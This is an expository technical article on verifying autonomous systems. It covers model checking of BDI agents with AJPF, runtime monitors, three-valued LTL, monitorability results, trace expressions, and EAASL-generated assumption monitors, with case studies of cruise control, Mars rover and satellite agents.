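# Verifying autonomous agents beyond their decision logic: runtime monitoring and verification of the whole system

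## What model checking a decision-maker proves, and what it leaves out

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. In their 2023 textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish it from an automatic system, which follows a script, and from an adaptive system, which adjusts continuously to its surroundings. A walking robot that takes shorter steps on ice is adaptive, but it begins to make choices if it can also turn aside to examine an object. Rovers, satellites, unmanned aircraft and inspection robots in nuclear stores need some autonomy because a human operator would be too far away, too slow or in danger. These machines can do serious damage, so engineers and regulators want evidence about how they will behave.

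Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system satisfies a written specification or to find an execution that violates it. Model checking, one form of it, explores every possible execution of a model or program to see whether a property holds. Researchers have applied model checking with some success to the decision-maker, the component of an autonomous system that chooses what to do next. The decision-maker depends on sensors, planners, controllers, communications, software infrastructure and the physical environment. This surrounding system needs other methods: monitors that check the system while it runs, mechanisms that block unsafe actions, and proofs that combine results about separate components.

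The division follows the way engineers build these machines. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), who set out the approach in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft with an airframe, an autopilot and a high-level decision-maker. Once the decision-maker has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there, and the decision-maker becomes involved again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

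### Agents with beliefs and plans

The decision-maker in this work is usually a BDI agent, a program with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and the world, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms come from philosophy, but in the program a belief is just an entry in a store of logical facts.

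The programmer also writes plans, which determine how the agent reacts to events. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, describe about the smallest agent possible, a safety supervisor for a wheeled inspection robot. Its one plan, in the BDI language Gwendolen, reads:

`+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;`

The plan is triggered when the agent gains the belief `too_close`. The guard, in braces, is a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan; here it is always true. The body issues the stop command and then adds the belief `stopped`.

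*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the cycle in which a Gwendolen agent runs. The agent polls its environment for perceptions, turns them into beliefs, selects an intention, finds a plan if the intention has none, carries out one step and polls again. New information can therefore arrive between any two steps of a plan, which makes it hard for a programmer to foresee every case.

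### Statements about traces

Each execution of a program produces a trace, a sequence of states or events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about traces. In LTL, □p means that p is true now and at every later point, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later point. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for instance that a robot never collides (□¬collision). A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for instance that the robot reaches its charger (◇at_charger). One collision refutes the safety property, but no finite part of a trace can refute the liveness property, since the robot might still reach the charger later. The operators can also be combined, so □(request → ◇reply) means that every request eventually gets a reply.

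To describe decisions, the logic must be able to refer to the agent's internal state. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018, first posted in 2013) uses a property language that adds several operators to LTL for this purpose. B p is true when p follows from the agent's beliefs, and G p is true when p is one of its goals. I p requires that the agent has the goal p and has selected a plan for achieving it. A p is true when p was the last action to change the environment and this agent performed it.

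### Two plans and four cases

Dennis's later survey *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, which has the same title as the 2013 article, gives a small example of what a model checker does with such a property. A robot's decision-maker has two plans. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. Other software has already reduced the sensor data to two true-or-false predicates, `obstacle` and `path`. The property to check is that an agent that believes there is an obstacle will try to stop, or □(B obstacle → ◇A stop). The two predicates give four cases, and the outcome depends on which plan has priority.

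| Predicates received | Stopping has priority | Path-following has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No plan applies | No plan applies |
| Obstacle only | Stop | Stop |
| Path only | Follow path | Follow path |
| Obstacle and path | Stop | Follow path (violation) |

If the priority is wrong, the robot drives towards an obstacle it has correctly detected. A tester who tried the two inputs separately would have missed the error. Dennis reports that such errors, where the programmer has not properly specified what to do when several events coincide, are typical of those the method finds.

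### Checking the program itself

Program model checking runs the real code, whereas many model checkers work on a model of the program, which somebody has to write and which may differ from the program. Java PathFinder is a program model checker for Java that uses a special virtual machine (the software layer that executes Java programs). The virtual machine records each point of choice, then returns to it and takes the other branch. Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, extends Java PathFinder to BDI agents. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can execute the same agent code that will later run on the robot.

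If there are several agents, a scheduler picks which one moves next. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), the checker can branch at each choice, follow one path to an end state, and then backtrack to try another. It uses a technique called state matching to reduce the number of states to explore. AJPF builds an automaton from the property and runs it in step with the program. If a path takes the automaton to an accepting state, that path violates the property, and AJPF returns it as a counterexample.

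AJPF can execute only Java, but a real robot gets its information from components in several languages, from middleware and ultimately from the physical world. The researchers therefore write a small Java environment that stands in for all of these. In the simplest version, this environment asserts or retracts each predicate at random, and AJPF explores both outcomes of every random choice. Dennis calls this an unstructured abstraction, meaning that any combination of inputs may reach the agent at any time.

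Such an environment is an over-approximation because it allows every sequence of inputs the real world could produce and many that it could not. If a property holds for all of these sequences, it holds for the real ones. However, a counterexample may depend on a situation that never arises. How often this happens is debatable. Dennis and colleagues, for example, checked a cruise control agent against a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same moment, and they note that a faulty sensor could report this seemingly absurd combination.

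The other drawback is the number of cases to check. With n predicates there are 2ⁿ possible inputs at each step, which means 4 for the obstacle-and-path robot, 16 for a cruise control agent with four predicates, 1,024 for ten predicates and 1,048,576 for twenty. Each step multiplies the number of possible input sequences, so over five rounds the cruise control agent can receive 16⁵, or 1,048,576, different sequences. State matching merges many of these, but the number of distinct states still tends to grow very fast, a problem known as state explosion.

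Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that moves a satellite into its place in a formation and switches fuel lines if a thruster fails. Checking it with AJPF took 33 states and 10 seconds when no thruster could fail, 2,890 states and a little over 7 minutes when one could, and 16,609 states and 1 hour 19 minutes when three could. The comparison is rough because the properties differed between runs. These were small problems, with a single target position and a placeholder for the name of the flight plan, and the researchers describe the technology as very slow. One remedy is a structured abstraction, which rules out some inputs by assumption.

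### What the proof says

Conventional verification of a safety property tries to establish □¬bad: nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace this with □B¬bad, in which the agent always believes that nothing bad is the case. Likewise the liveness property ◇good becomes ◇B good. Fisher and colleagues add a condition on intentions:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

The proof establishes that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. For the cruise control agent, the verified property was □(A accelerate → B safe), which means that whenever the car's agent accelerates, it believes the car is a safe distance from the one in front. The proof does not establish that the car really is at a safe distance.

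Fisher and colleagues defend this kind of proof by arguing that nobody can model the real world precisely enough to guarantee the effects of an action, and that we judge people by a similar standard. We regard drivers as behaving safely if they take account of the available information and competently make the safest decision. The approach also distinguishes a robot that causes harm through ignorance from one that knew of the danger and went ahead. The comparison with people works well for deciding who or what was at fault, but less well for preventing accidents, since an honest mistake does as much damage as a reckless choice. The article therefore lists the accuracy of the system's beliefs as something to analyze separately.

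### Three gaps

The most obvious gap is that the agent's beliefs may be false. Dennis and colleagues considered a robot searching a grid for an earthquake survivor. Using AJPF, they proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To prove that the robot actually finds the survivor, they also had to assume that it believes it sees a human exactly when one is in its square, that it believes it is in a given square exactly when it is there, and that the survivor does not move. With these assumptions, an automatic prover completed the argument for a three-by-three grid, but the proof fails if the survivor can move.

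The same weakness is even clearer in the inspection robot's supervisor. Benjumea and colleagues verified □(B too_close → ◇B stopped), which means that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. But the plan adds the belief `stopped` directly after issuing the stop command, so the property would hold even if the wheels kept turning.

A second possibility is that the environment behaves in a way the proof did not allow for. Ferrando and colleagues imagine a cruise control program that crashes if the driver presses both pedals at once. If the verification environment never supplies that combination, the proof succeeds, but the real system crashes the first time a driver does it. Unstructured abstractions are safer in this respect but still rely on assumptions. In the satellite study, the researchers excluded malicious messages and let the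 inputs change only when the agent acted, on the simplifying assumption that reasoning takes no time. Some of the theorems also assumed that executing any flight plan would bring the satellite to its position, which the researchers concede is unlikely ever to be guaranteed.

An environment model can also supply too few percepts to test the property. The verification environment printed in *Safe-ROS* randomly supplies either the percept `stopped` or nothing. Unless `too_close` reaches the agent by some route outside that listing, the agent never believes `too_close` during checking, and the verified implication is true only because its condition is never met.

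Finally, other components may fail even when the agent's beliefs and choices are both correct. A stop command does nothing if the message is lost on its way to the motors. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) faced this problem with a simulated Mars rover in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*. They used AJPF to show that whenever the agent executes the action of moving to a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there. Because AJPF can check only agent programs, they modelled the message passing between the rover's software modules in a different formalism and checked it with a different tool. They used a third tool for the interface between agent and environment. They considered the modules' C++ and Python code out of reach of formal verification, so they relied on runtime monitors for that part. The researchers left linking all these results in one framework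 for future work.

### Why researchers isolate the decision-maker anyway

The traditional way to verify the whole system in a single model is to use a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete modes with equations for continuous motion. Dennis and colleagues object that such models scale badly as the decisions become more complex, and that the checker must often treat the whole system as one unit, so changing one part limits the reuse of earlier results. A separate decision-maker is much easier to explore because its choices are discrete. They rarely depend on a sensor's exact value, only on whether the value has crossed some threshold.

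One can also inspect a BDI agent's reasons. Neural networks can act autonomously too, but Fisher and colleagues point out that the reasons for their actions are often opaque. The same problem arises with language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions. With a BDI agent, the property being checked can refer to what the agent believed and intended, so one can check why it made a choice as well as which choice it made. This has some value for certification. A safety case for a piloted aircraft usually just assumes that the pilot will try to keep it safe, whereas an agent's intentions can be examined.

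The third advantage is that the checker runs the deployed code, and in the satellite study it found real mistakes. The team had tested the agent in simulation and on a physical test bed before model checking it. AJPF exposed cases that the tests had missed, such as a thruster that breaks after the agent has aborted its manoeuvre, or one that breaks again after a successful repair, and the programmers added plans to deal with them. Fisher and colleagues describe another bug, in which a message that arrived during a repair could leave a satellite trying to move to two places at once.

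Designers still build on this separation. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design, not yet implemented, in which a BDI agent makes the executive decisions and machine learning handles only narrower functions such as vision. AJPF would check the agent's code before deployment, so the check would not slow the agent in operation. *Safe-ROS* gives the verified agent a smaller role. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot, and the agent only watches for obstacles and overrides the navigation when one comes too close.

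The original requirement was that the robot stop immediately on detecting an obstacle within 5 cm. AJPF cannot express explicit timing, so the verified version requires only that the robot eventually believes it has stopped. In laboratory tests, Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles around while the robot was working, and it stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. The sensor processing, the operating system and the Robot Operating System (ROS), the middleware that carries the robot's messages, remain unverified. Stopping is also not always safe, since the robot may come to rest next to a hazard.

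## How a runtime monitor reaches a verdict

In runtime verification, a program called a monitor reads a running system's events one by one and reports whether the trace satisfies or violates a formal specification. The monitor follows only the execution that happens, so it avoids state explosion. It also needs no model of the system, which makes it useful for components that nobody can verify in advance, like the Mars rover's C++ and Python modules. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, add the condition that the monitor must be able to see the relevant actions.

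### Choosing and reporting events

The engineer first decides which events the monitor will receive, and then adds code to the system to report them, a step called instrumentation. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in Movec, a language for monitor specifications. The system in the example dispatches events such as keystrokes and sensor readings to software components. The specification names four kinds of function call, which register a component for an event, unregister it, broadcast an event to all components, or notify one component. A tool generates the monitor and inserts its code into the program, so that each of these calls also sends an event to the monitor.

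The property in this example gives registered components priority. If a component registers and later unregisters, in between the system must not broadcast the event until it has notified that component. The developer also writes handlers, pieces of code that run when the monitor reaches a verdict. One handler logs a message if the trace satisfies the property, and the other raises an alarm if the trace violates it. The tool creates a separate monitor for each pair of component and event, so a large program can have a great many monitors.

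The natural place to instrument a BDI agent is its boundary with the environment. The monitor Ferrando and colleagues built receives an event whenever the environment asserts or removes a belief or the agent performs an action. It cannot detect a faulty sensor directly, because a false belief produces the same event as a true one.

A monitor can sometimes infer an event that it does not observe. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) compares several small systems in which a monitor cannot see an error but can see the later output. If the output always changes after an error, a monitor with a model of the system can infer that the error occurred. If the output stays the same, no monitor can detect the error. In an intermediate case, the output eventually changes, but the delay has no upper limit.

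A monitor's verdict can also depend on the order of events. Two processes that run at the same time may report their actions in either order, depending on the scheduler. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) proposes writing specifications in a logic that treats all orders of independent actions as equivalent, so that the monitor gives the same verdict for each. However, these monitors can be vastly larger than those for ordinary LTL.

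### Three verdicts

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor only ever has a finite prefix, the part of the trace produced so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart dealt with this by defining three-valued LTL, or LTL₃. For a prefix u and a property φ, the verdict is:

- **true** if uσ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation σ;
- **false** if uσ violates φ for every infinite continuation σ;
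- **unknown**, written "?", in all other cases.

A verdict of true or false is permanent, because every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one.

The verdict for a formula cannot always be computed from the verdicts for its parts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, discuss the formula ◇a ∨ ◇¬a. It is true before anything has happened, since at every step a either holds or does not, but each half is still unknown. The halves of ◇b ∨ ◇¬c are also unknown at the start, but so is the whole formula. Amjad and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning to each formula the set of traces that settle it, which can be built from the sets for its parts.

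### Three properties on one trace

Suppose a robot produces the events in this table. The last column adds a time limit to the property before it.

| Time | Event | Never collide: □¬collision | Eventually reach the charger: ◇at_charger | Every request is eventually answered: □(request → ◇reply) | Every request is answered within 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | request | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 4 s | reply | ? | ? | ? | ? |
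| 9 s | at_charger | ? | true | ? | ? |
| 12 s | request | ? | true | ? | ? |
| 15 s | collision | false | true | ? | ? |
| 18 s | (none) | false | true | ? | false |

The monitor for "never collide" can report false but never true, and the monitor for "eventually reach the charger" can report true but never false.

The monitor never reaches a verdict on the request property. Whatever has happened so far, the robot could answer at every later step, which would satisfy the property, or it could receive another request and never answer again, which would violate it. The monitor therefore reports "?" at every step.

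With a time limit, a monitor can detect a violation after a finite time. The request at 12 seconds needs a reply by 17 seconds, so if none has arrived by 18 seconds, no continuation can repair the trace. No event occurs at that moment, so the monitor needs a clock as well as a stream of events. For this reason, *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) defines verdicts for a finite trace together with the current time. Adding a time limit makes the requirement stricter, since a reply after six seconds satisfies the original property but violates the new one, so whoever chooses the limit has to justify it.

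All of these verdicts assume that every continuation is possible, but a reliable model of the system, if one exists, can rule some out. One of Bollig's examples is a system that performs routine steps, then signals exactly one success or one error, and afterwards performs only routine steps. Once the success signal arrives, a monitor that uses this model can report that no error will ever occur, which it could never do without the model. The verdict may be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

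### Building the monitor

The standard construction, also by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, turns an LTL formula into a finite-state machine that outputs a verdict after each event. It starts from Büchi automata, finite automata that read infinite traces and accept a trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Leucker describes these steps:

1. Translate φ and its negation ¬φ into two Büchi automata. The first accepts the traces that satisfy the property, and the second accepts those that violate it.
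2. For each state of each automaton, check whether any infinite trace is acceptable from there (the emptiness check). Mark the states where there is one as the accepting states of a new automaton that reads finite traces.
3. Make both new automata deterministic. Each state of the deterministic version is a set of states that the old automaton could be in, so every event leads to exactly one next state.
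4. Run the two side by side as one machine, their product. If the automaton for φ rejects the prefix, no continuation can satisfy φ and the output is false. If the automaton for ¬φ rejects it, no continuation can violate φ and the output is true. If both accept, the output is "?".

For □¬collision, the property's automaton stays in its only state until a collision occurs, and then it has no transition to take. The automaton for the negation accepts any sequence that contains a collision, so every prefix has an acceptable continuation. The monitor therefore outputs "?" until the first collision and false from then on. It has two states after the tool merges equivalent ones. For □(request → ◇reply), neither automaton ever rejects a prefix, so the merged monitor has a single state, with the output "?".

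The Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the deterministic version can be exponentially larger again. Both are built before the system runs, so during operation the monitor only has to look up the next state. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, tested a prototype of an extended version of this construction on more than 100,000 random formulas. Build time grew exponentially with the size of the formula, but the time to process an event settled at about 0.001 milliseconds.

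### Which properties are monitorable

Under the usual definition, a property is monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a verdict of true or false. The request property does not meet this condition, but all safety properties do. So do co-safety properties (such as reaching the charger), which a finite trace can always confirm when they hold.

Some properties are monitorable without belonging to either class. Bollig gives the formula ◇p ∨ □r, which could mean that the robot eventually reaches its charger or its battery always stays above some minimum. A verdict is always possible, because the robot might still reach the charger. But if the battery drops below the minimum and the robot never reaches the charger, the trace violates the property and the monitor will never report the violation.

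Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition that excludes such cases, under which a property is monitorable only if a monitor can detect every violation or every satisfaction. A weaker definition requires only that at least one finite trace gets a verdict. The terminology is confusing because Grosen and colleagues use "strongly monitorable" for the usual definition, while Amjad and colleagues reserve the term for properties on which every infinite trace gets a verdict after finitely many steps. Amjad and colleagues arrange these notions in a hierarchy and prove the relations between them in the proof assistant Isabelle.

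Until 2025 this theory covered only the order of events, not real time. Grosen and colleagues then studied properties given as timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. They proved that an algorithm can decide monitorability for deterministic timed Muller automata, but that no algorithm can do so for nondeterministic timed Büchi automata in general. In the deterministic case, one can also compute how many events and how much time must pass before a verdict is possible, so there is no need to consult the monitor earlier.

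Amara and colleagues instead studied logical formulas, including those of metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL. Its basic temporal operator is "until", and ◇p is shorthand for "true until p". They proved that a monitor can detect every violation of a formula if each "until" without a time constraint lies under an odd number of negations. If each lies under an even number, a monitor can detect every satisfaction.

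This rule explains the last two columns of the table. The formula □(request → ◇reply) is equivalent to

¬◇(request ∧ ¬◇reply).

The first ◇ is under one negation and the second is under two, so neither half of the rule applies. If the reply has a time limit, the second ◇ no longer counts. The remaining ◇ is under an odd number of negations, so a monitor can detect every violation.

### Monitoring part of a property

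Developers usually discard a property that is not monitorable, but some traces may still lead to a verdict. Ciccone and colleagues consider the formula

(a ∧ ◇b) ∨ (c ∧ □◇d),

where exactly one event happens at each step. The trace must either start with a and later contain b, or start with c and contain d infinitely often. If it starts with c, no verdict is possible. If it starts with a, the monitor can report true as soon as b occurs, and if it starts with b or d, the monitor can report false at once.

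The method replaces the formula with two monitorable approximations. The first, here a ∨ c, is the smallest safety property that contains all the traces satisfying the formula, and it produces exactly the same false verdicts as the formula. The second, a ∧ ◇b, is the largest co-safety property contained in the formula, and it produces exactly the same true verdicts. Together they give six possible outputs: true, false, unknown, unknown but never false, unknown but never true, and "give up". The monitor outputs "give up" when the first approximation has become true and the second false, because no later event can then produce a true or false verdict for the original formula.

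Chen and colleagues had earlier divided finite traces into the same six classes for practical reasons. The classes identify when a monitor can no longer reach a verdict, so the system can remove it to save memory and time. They also identify unnecessary handlers. For example, a developer might require any component that registers at the start to unregister eventually. No finite trace can violate this requirement, so a handler that raises an alarm for violations would never run.

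A monitor can also report a provisional verdict. RV-LTL, a variant of LTL₃, replaces "unknown" with the verdict that would apply if the execution stopped at that point. Amjad and colleagues are sceptical of this approach and give the example of a light that alternates between on and off, monitored for the property that it is on infinitely often. The light satisfies this property, but the provisional verdict changes every time the light switches.

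### Trace expressions

Monitors can also be specified in languages other than LTL. Ferrando and colleagues use trace expressions, which directly describe the permitted sequences of events. The simplest expression is ε, which permits only the empty trace. The others are built with six operators. In the table, θ is an event type, a set of events that the specification treats alike.

| Operator | Notation | Permitted traces |
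|---|---|---|
| Prefix | θ:τ | An event from θ, then a trace of τ |
| Union | τ₁ ∨ τ₂ | A trace of τ₁ or a trace of τ₂ |
| Concatenation | τ₁ · τ₂ | A trace of τ₁ followed by a trace of τ₂ |
| Intersection | τ₁ ∧ τ₂ | A trace that both τ₁ and τ₂ permit |
| Shuffle | τ₁ \| τ₂ | A trace of τ₁ and a trace of τ₂, interleaved in any way |
| Filter | θ≫τ | Any trace whose events from θ, taken alone, form a trace of τ |

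An expression may also refer to itself, which allows repetition. The following pair has the same structure as an example by Ferrando and colleagues, but with the events of a robot:

τ = (dock:τ₁) ∨ (patrol:τ)

τ₁ = (charge:ε) | (upload:ε)

The robot may patrol any number of times. Once it docks, it must charge its battery and upload its data, in either order. The monitor stores the current expression and rewrites it after each event:

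| Event | Expression after the event |
|---|---|
| (start) | τ |
| patrol | τ |
| dock | (charge:ε) \| (upload:ε) |
| upload | (charge:ε) \| ε |
| charge | ε \| ε |

If the robot goes on patrol straight after docking, no rule applies to that event, so the monitor reports an error. It also reports an error if the robot shuts down after uploading but before charging, because the remaining expression does not permit the empty trace. LTL₃ would not treat the shutdown as a violation, since it assumes every trace continues.

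Trace expressions can describe some sets of traces that LTL cannot, including context-free ones, which involve matching or nesting to any depth. Suppose that a robot collects some number of rock samples and must then deposit exactly as many. One can write this as

N = ε ∨ (collect:(N · (deposit:ε))).

Each `collect` adds another `deposit` to the end of the expression. After two samples, the monitor holds (N · (deposit:ε)) · (deposit:ε), and it permits the robot to stop only after both deposits. A monitor built from an LTL formula has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count an unlimited number of samples.

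This extra power makes monitoring take more computation, because the expression grows with every sample. If no event makes the expression larger, as with the docking robot, the time per event stays below a fixed limit however long the trace becomes. Ferrando and colleagues used only expressions that do not grow for cruise control and a simulated Mars rover, and left the greater expressive power for future work.

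### One real execution or every modelled one

A model checker covers all executions of a model, while a monitor covers one execution of the real system, and only as far as it has run. A true verdict therefore applies to that execution alone, and the next one may violate the property. But a false verdict on an LTL property also refutes the claim that all executions satisfy it, as *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) points out. If a model checker had proved the property, and the monitor reports events correctly, the model must have left out that execution.

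The two methods can also handle different properties. The property that AJPF proved for the inspection robot's supervisor, □(B too_close → ◇B stopped), has the same form as the request property, so a monitor for it would report "?" forever. AJPF could not verify the original requirement that the robot stop immediately, but a monitor with a clock can check that it stops within a fixed time. If the monitor receives wheel speeds instead of the agent's beliefs, it can also check that the wheels have stopped.

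## Checking at runtime the assumptions made in a proof

A structured abstraction speeds up a proof in AJPF by assuming that some inputs never occur. The proof does not cover those inputs, so it matters whether the real environment ever produces them.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, proposed writing the assumptions once and generating two programs from them. One is the Java environment that AJPF uses for the proof. The other is a monitor that reads the running system's events and reports any that the assumptions rule out. If a violation occurs during testing, the developer revises the assumptions, regenerates both programs, and repeats the proof and the tests. After deployment, Dennis notes, the system could log the violation, hand control to a person or enter a fail-safe mode.

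### Three kinds of assumption

In the 2018 version, the developer had to write the assumptions as trace expressions, which people without training in formal verification found difficult. Ferrando and colleagues therefore added a simpler language in 2021, EAASL (Environment Assumptions for Autonomous Systems Language), and a compiler that turns it into trace expressions. An EAASL specification names the agent and lists the beliefs it can receive from the environment and the actions it can perform. This information alone describes an unstructured abstraction, to which the developer then adds three kinds of constraints.

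| Constraint | Example | Assumption about the world |
|---|---|---|
| when | `when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe` | The driver accelerates only while it is safe |
| before | `car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit` | The car does not reach the speed limit until the driver has accelerated at least once |
| cause | `the action control_mast(open) causes curiosity to believe mast(open)` | Every command to open the rover's mast succeeds |

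A "when" constraint must hold continuously, so the monitor tracks which of the two beliefs are currently present. The constraint is violated if `driver_accelerates` arrives while `safe` is absent, or if `safe` is removed while `driver_accelerates` is present. A driver who is already accelerating when the road ahead becomes unsafe therefore also breaks the assumption.

A "before" constraint restricts only the order of events. For example, once the driver has accelerated, the car may reach the speed limit at any later time, even if the driver is no longer pressing the pedal. A "cause" constraint links an action to its result. After the rover's agent sends the command to open the mast, the monitor accepts no other action until the belief `mast(open)` has arrived.

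Constraints reduce the number of belief sets that AJPF explores when model checking the cruise control agent. Without them, AJPF explores all 16 subsets of the agent's four beliefs (`safe`, `driver_accelerates`, `at_speed_limit` and `driver_brakes`) at each step. The "when" constraint removes the four sets in which the driver accelerates although it is not safe. Of the remaining 12, six contain `at_speed_limit`, and the "before" constraint excludes these until the driver has accelerated. AJPF therefore explores six sets at each step until then and 12 afterwards. A "cause" constraint removes every set that lacks the expected belief immediately after the action.

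The two generated programs do not match perfectly. The Java environment supplies a whole set of beliefs at once, but the monitor receives changes one at a time. When the road becomes safe and the driver accelerates at the same moment, AJPF allows this, but the monitor reports a violation if it receives `driver_accelerates` first. Ferrando and colleagues do not prove that the generated environment behaves as the trace expression specifies, but leave this for future work.

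### The cruise control study

The cruise control agent accelerates towards the speed limit if it believes this is safe and the driver is not using the pedals. It brakes when it loses the belief `safe`. The researchers checked this property:

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

It means that once the car has believed it is safe, any later period in which it believes neither that it is safe nor that it is braking must end.

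With an unstructured environment written by hand, AJPF needed 7,378 states and 12 minutes 7 seconds to prove the property. An environment generated from EAASL without constraints gave the same figures, which suggests the translation works correctly, at least in this case. With the "when" and "before" constraints from the table, AJPF needed 2,947 states and 4 minutes 33 seconds, about 40% of the states and 38% of the time needed without them.

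The "before" constraint is questionable, however. Ferrando and colleagues justify it by saying that a car must have accelerated to reach the speed limit. But the belief `driver_accelerates` is about the driver, and the purpose of cruise control is to accelerate without the driver. If the agent reached the speed limit by itself, as its first plan is meant to make it do, the monitor would report a violation. EAASL also allows an action here, so `car performs accelerate before believing at_speed_limit` would have been closer to the stated reason. A monitor is useful for finding mistakes like this, since the proof succeeds either way.

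The original agent could override the driver by refusing to accelerate in unsafe conditions and by braking even if the driver was pressing the accelerator. Many people think an autonomous vehicle should not do this, so the researchers removed these restrictions. The property is false for the modified program in an unstructured environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can prevent the car from ever braking. AJPF proved the property under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe.

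The team then ran the modified program in a motorway simulator where the driver could accelerate at any time. Accelerating in unsafe conditions could make the car crash. The monitor did nothing to stop the car, but it logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, recording the event and the state of the trace expression that did not permit it.

Monitoring took about 0.5 milliseconds per event on average, and this time did not increase over a trace of 500 events. The program used almost the same amount of memory with the monitor as without it.

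### The Mars rover study

In the cruise control study, the constraints sped up a proof that was already feasible. In the second study, which used a simulation of the Curiosity rover, AJPF could not finish the proof without constraints. The rover patrols four waypoints, and at some of them it opens or closes its mast and arm. The agent has eight possible beliefs about its environment, so an unstructured environment can supply 256 sets of beliefs at each step.

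The specification contains nine constraints. Three "before" constraints require the wheels, mast and arm to be ready before the rover can complete a movement. Two "when" constraints state that neither the mast nor the arm can be both open and closed at the same time, which leaves 144 of the 256 sets. Four "cause" constraints state that commands to open or close the mast or arm always succeed.

The property requires that if the agent believes it is patrolling waypoint a with the mast open and the arm closed, it must eventually believe it is patrolling waypoint b with the mast closed and the arm open. AJPF ran out of memory with the unstructured environment, but with the constraints it proved the property in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states.

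Even with unlimited memory, the proof would probably have failed without the "cause" constraints. In an unstructured environment, the agent might never receive the belief that the mast has closed, and then the property would be false. The constraints exclude this possibility.

The monitor was tested in a simulation in which the mast failed to open. The agent sent the command, but the belief `mast(open)` never arrived. The monitor reported a violation when the agent issued its next command, to turn the wheels. The monitor took about 0.68 milliseconds per event on average, slightly more than in the cruise control study, because the trace expression was more complex and the computer was under a heavier load from other tasks.

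### How much a violation tells an operator

A violation shows that the proof no longer applies to the current execution, but the system may still be safe. In the cruise control example, if the driver accelerates in unsafe conditions, the monitor reports the same violation for both versions of the program. AJPF had proved the property of the original program without any assumptions about the driver, so for that program the violation does not matter. For the modified program, it may come just before a crash. Ferrando and colleagues say that distinguishing dangerous violations from acceptable ones was outside the scope of their work.

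A developer could identify some harmless violations in advance by repeating the proof with one constraint left out at a time. If the proof still succeeds, the omitted constraint only saved time. This would work for the cruise control agent, but AJPF might run out of memory again for the rover.

A monitor may also report a violation late. When the mast failed, the monitor did not report the violation until the agent acted again, because the constraint contains no time limit. If the agent had been programmed to wait for the mast before doing anything else, the monitor would have reported nothing during the wait. Versions of trace expressions with time limits exist, but EAASL does not use them.

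The more serious limitation is that the monitor checks only assumptions that somebody wrote down. For example, the generated Java environment changes the agent's percepts only when the agent performs an action or goes to sleep, much as in the satellite study. The monitor accepts belief changes and actions in any order unless a constraint forbids that order, so it does not detect when a real percept changes while the agent is still reasoning.

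The monitor also does not detect false beliefs. If a faulty sensor reports that the road is safe, the driver can accelerate into danger without violating the "when" constraint. A run without violations therefore means only that the events reported so far have agreed with the listed constraints.

### ModelPlex: deriving the monitor from the proof

True-or-false beliefs are enough to describe many decisions, but they cannot express how quickly a tank fills or how far a car travels before it stops. Engineers describe these with hybrid models, which combine a program for the controller with differential equations for the physical process. Like AJPF's proofs, a safety proof about a hybrid model applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a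 monitor from the model and prove that the monitor is correct.

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the amount of water in the tank, m the maximum, f the net flow into the tank and ε the longest time between two control decisions. The model is a program that repeats the following cycle any number of times:

1. The controller chooses any flow f between −1 litre per second and (m − x)/ε.
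2. The clock t restarts from zero.
3. The water level changes at rate f (in symbols, x′ = f) while the clock runs. This phase lasts at most ε seconds, and the level cannot fall below zero.

At the greatest permitted inflow, the tank takes exactly ε seconds to fill, and by then the controller can choose a new flow. One can therefore prove that the level always stays between 0 and m if it starts there. The proof covers every controller that keeps f within its limit, however it chooses the flow.

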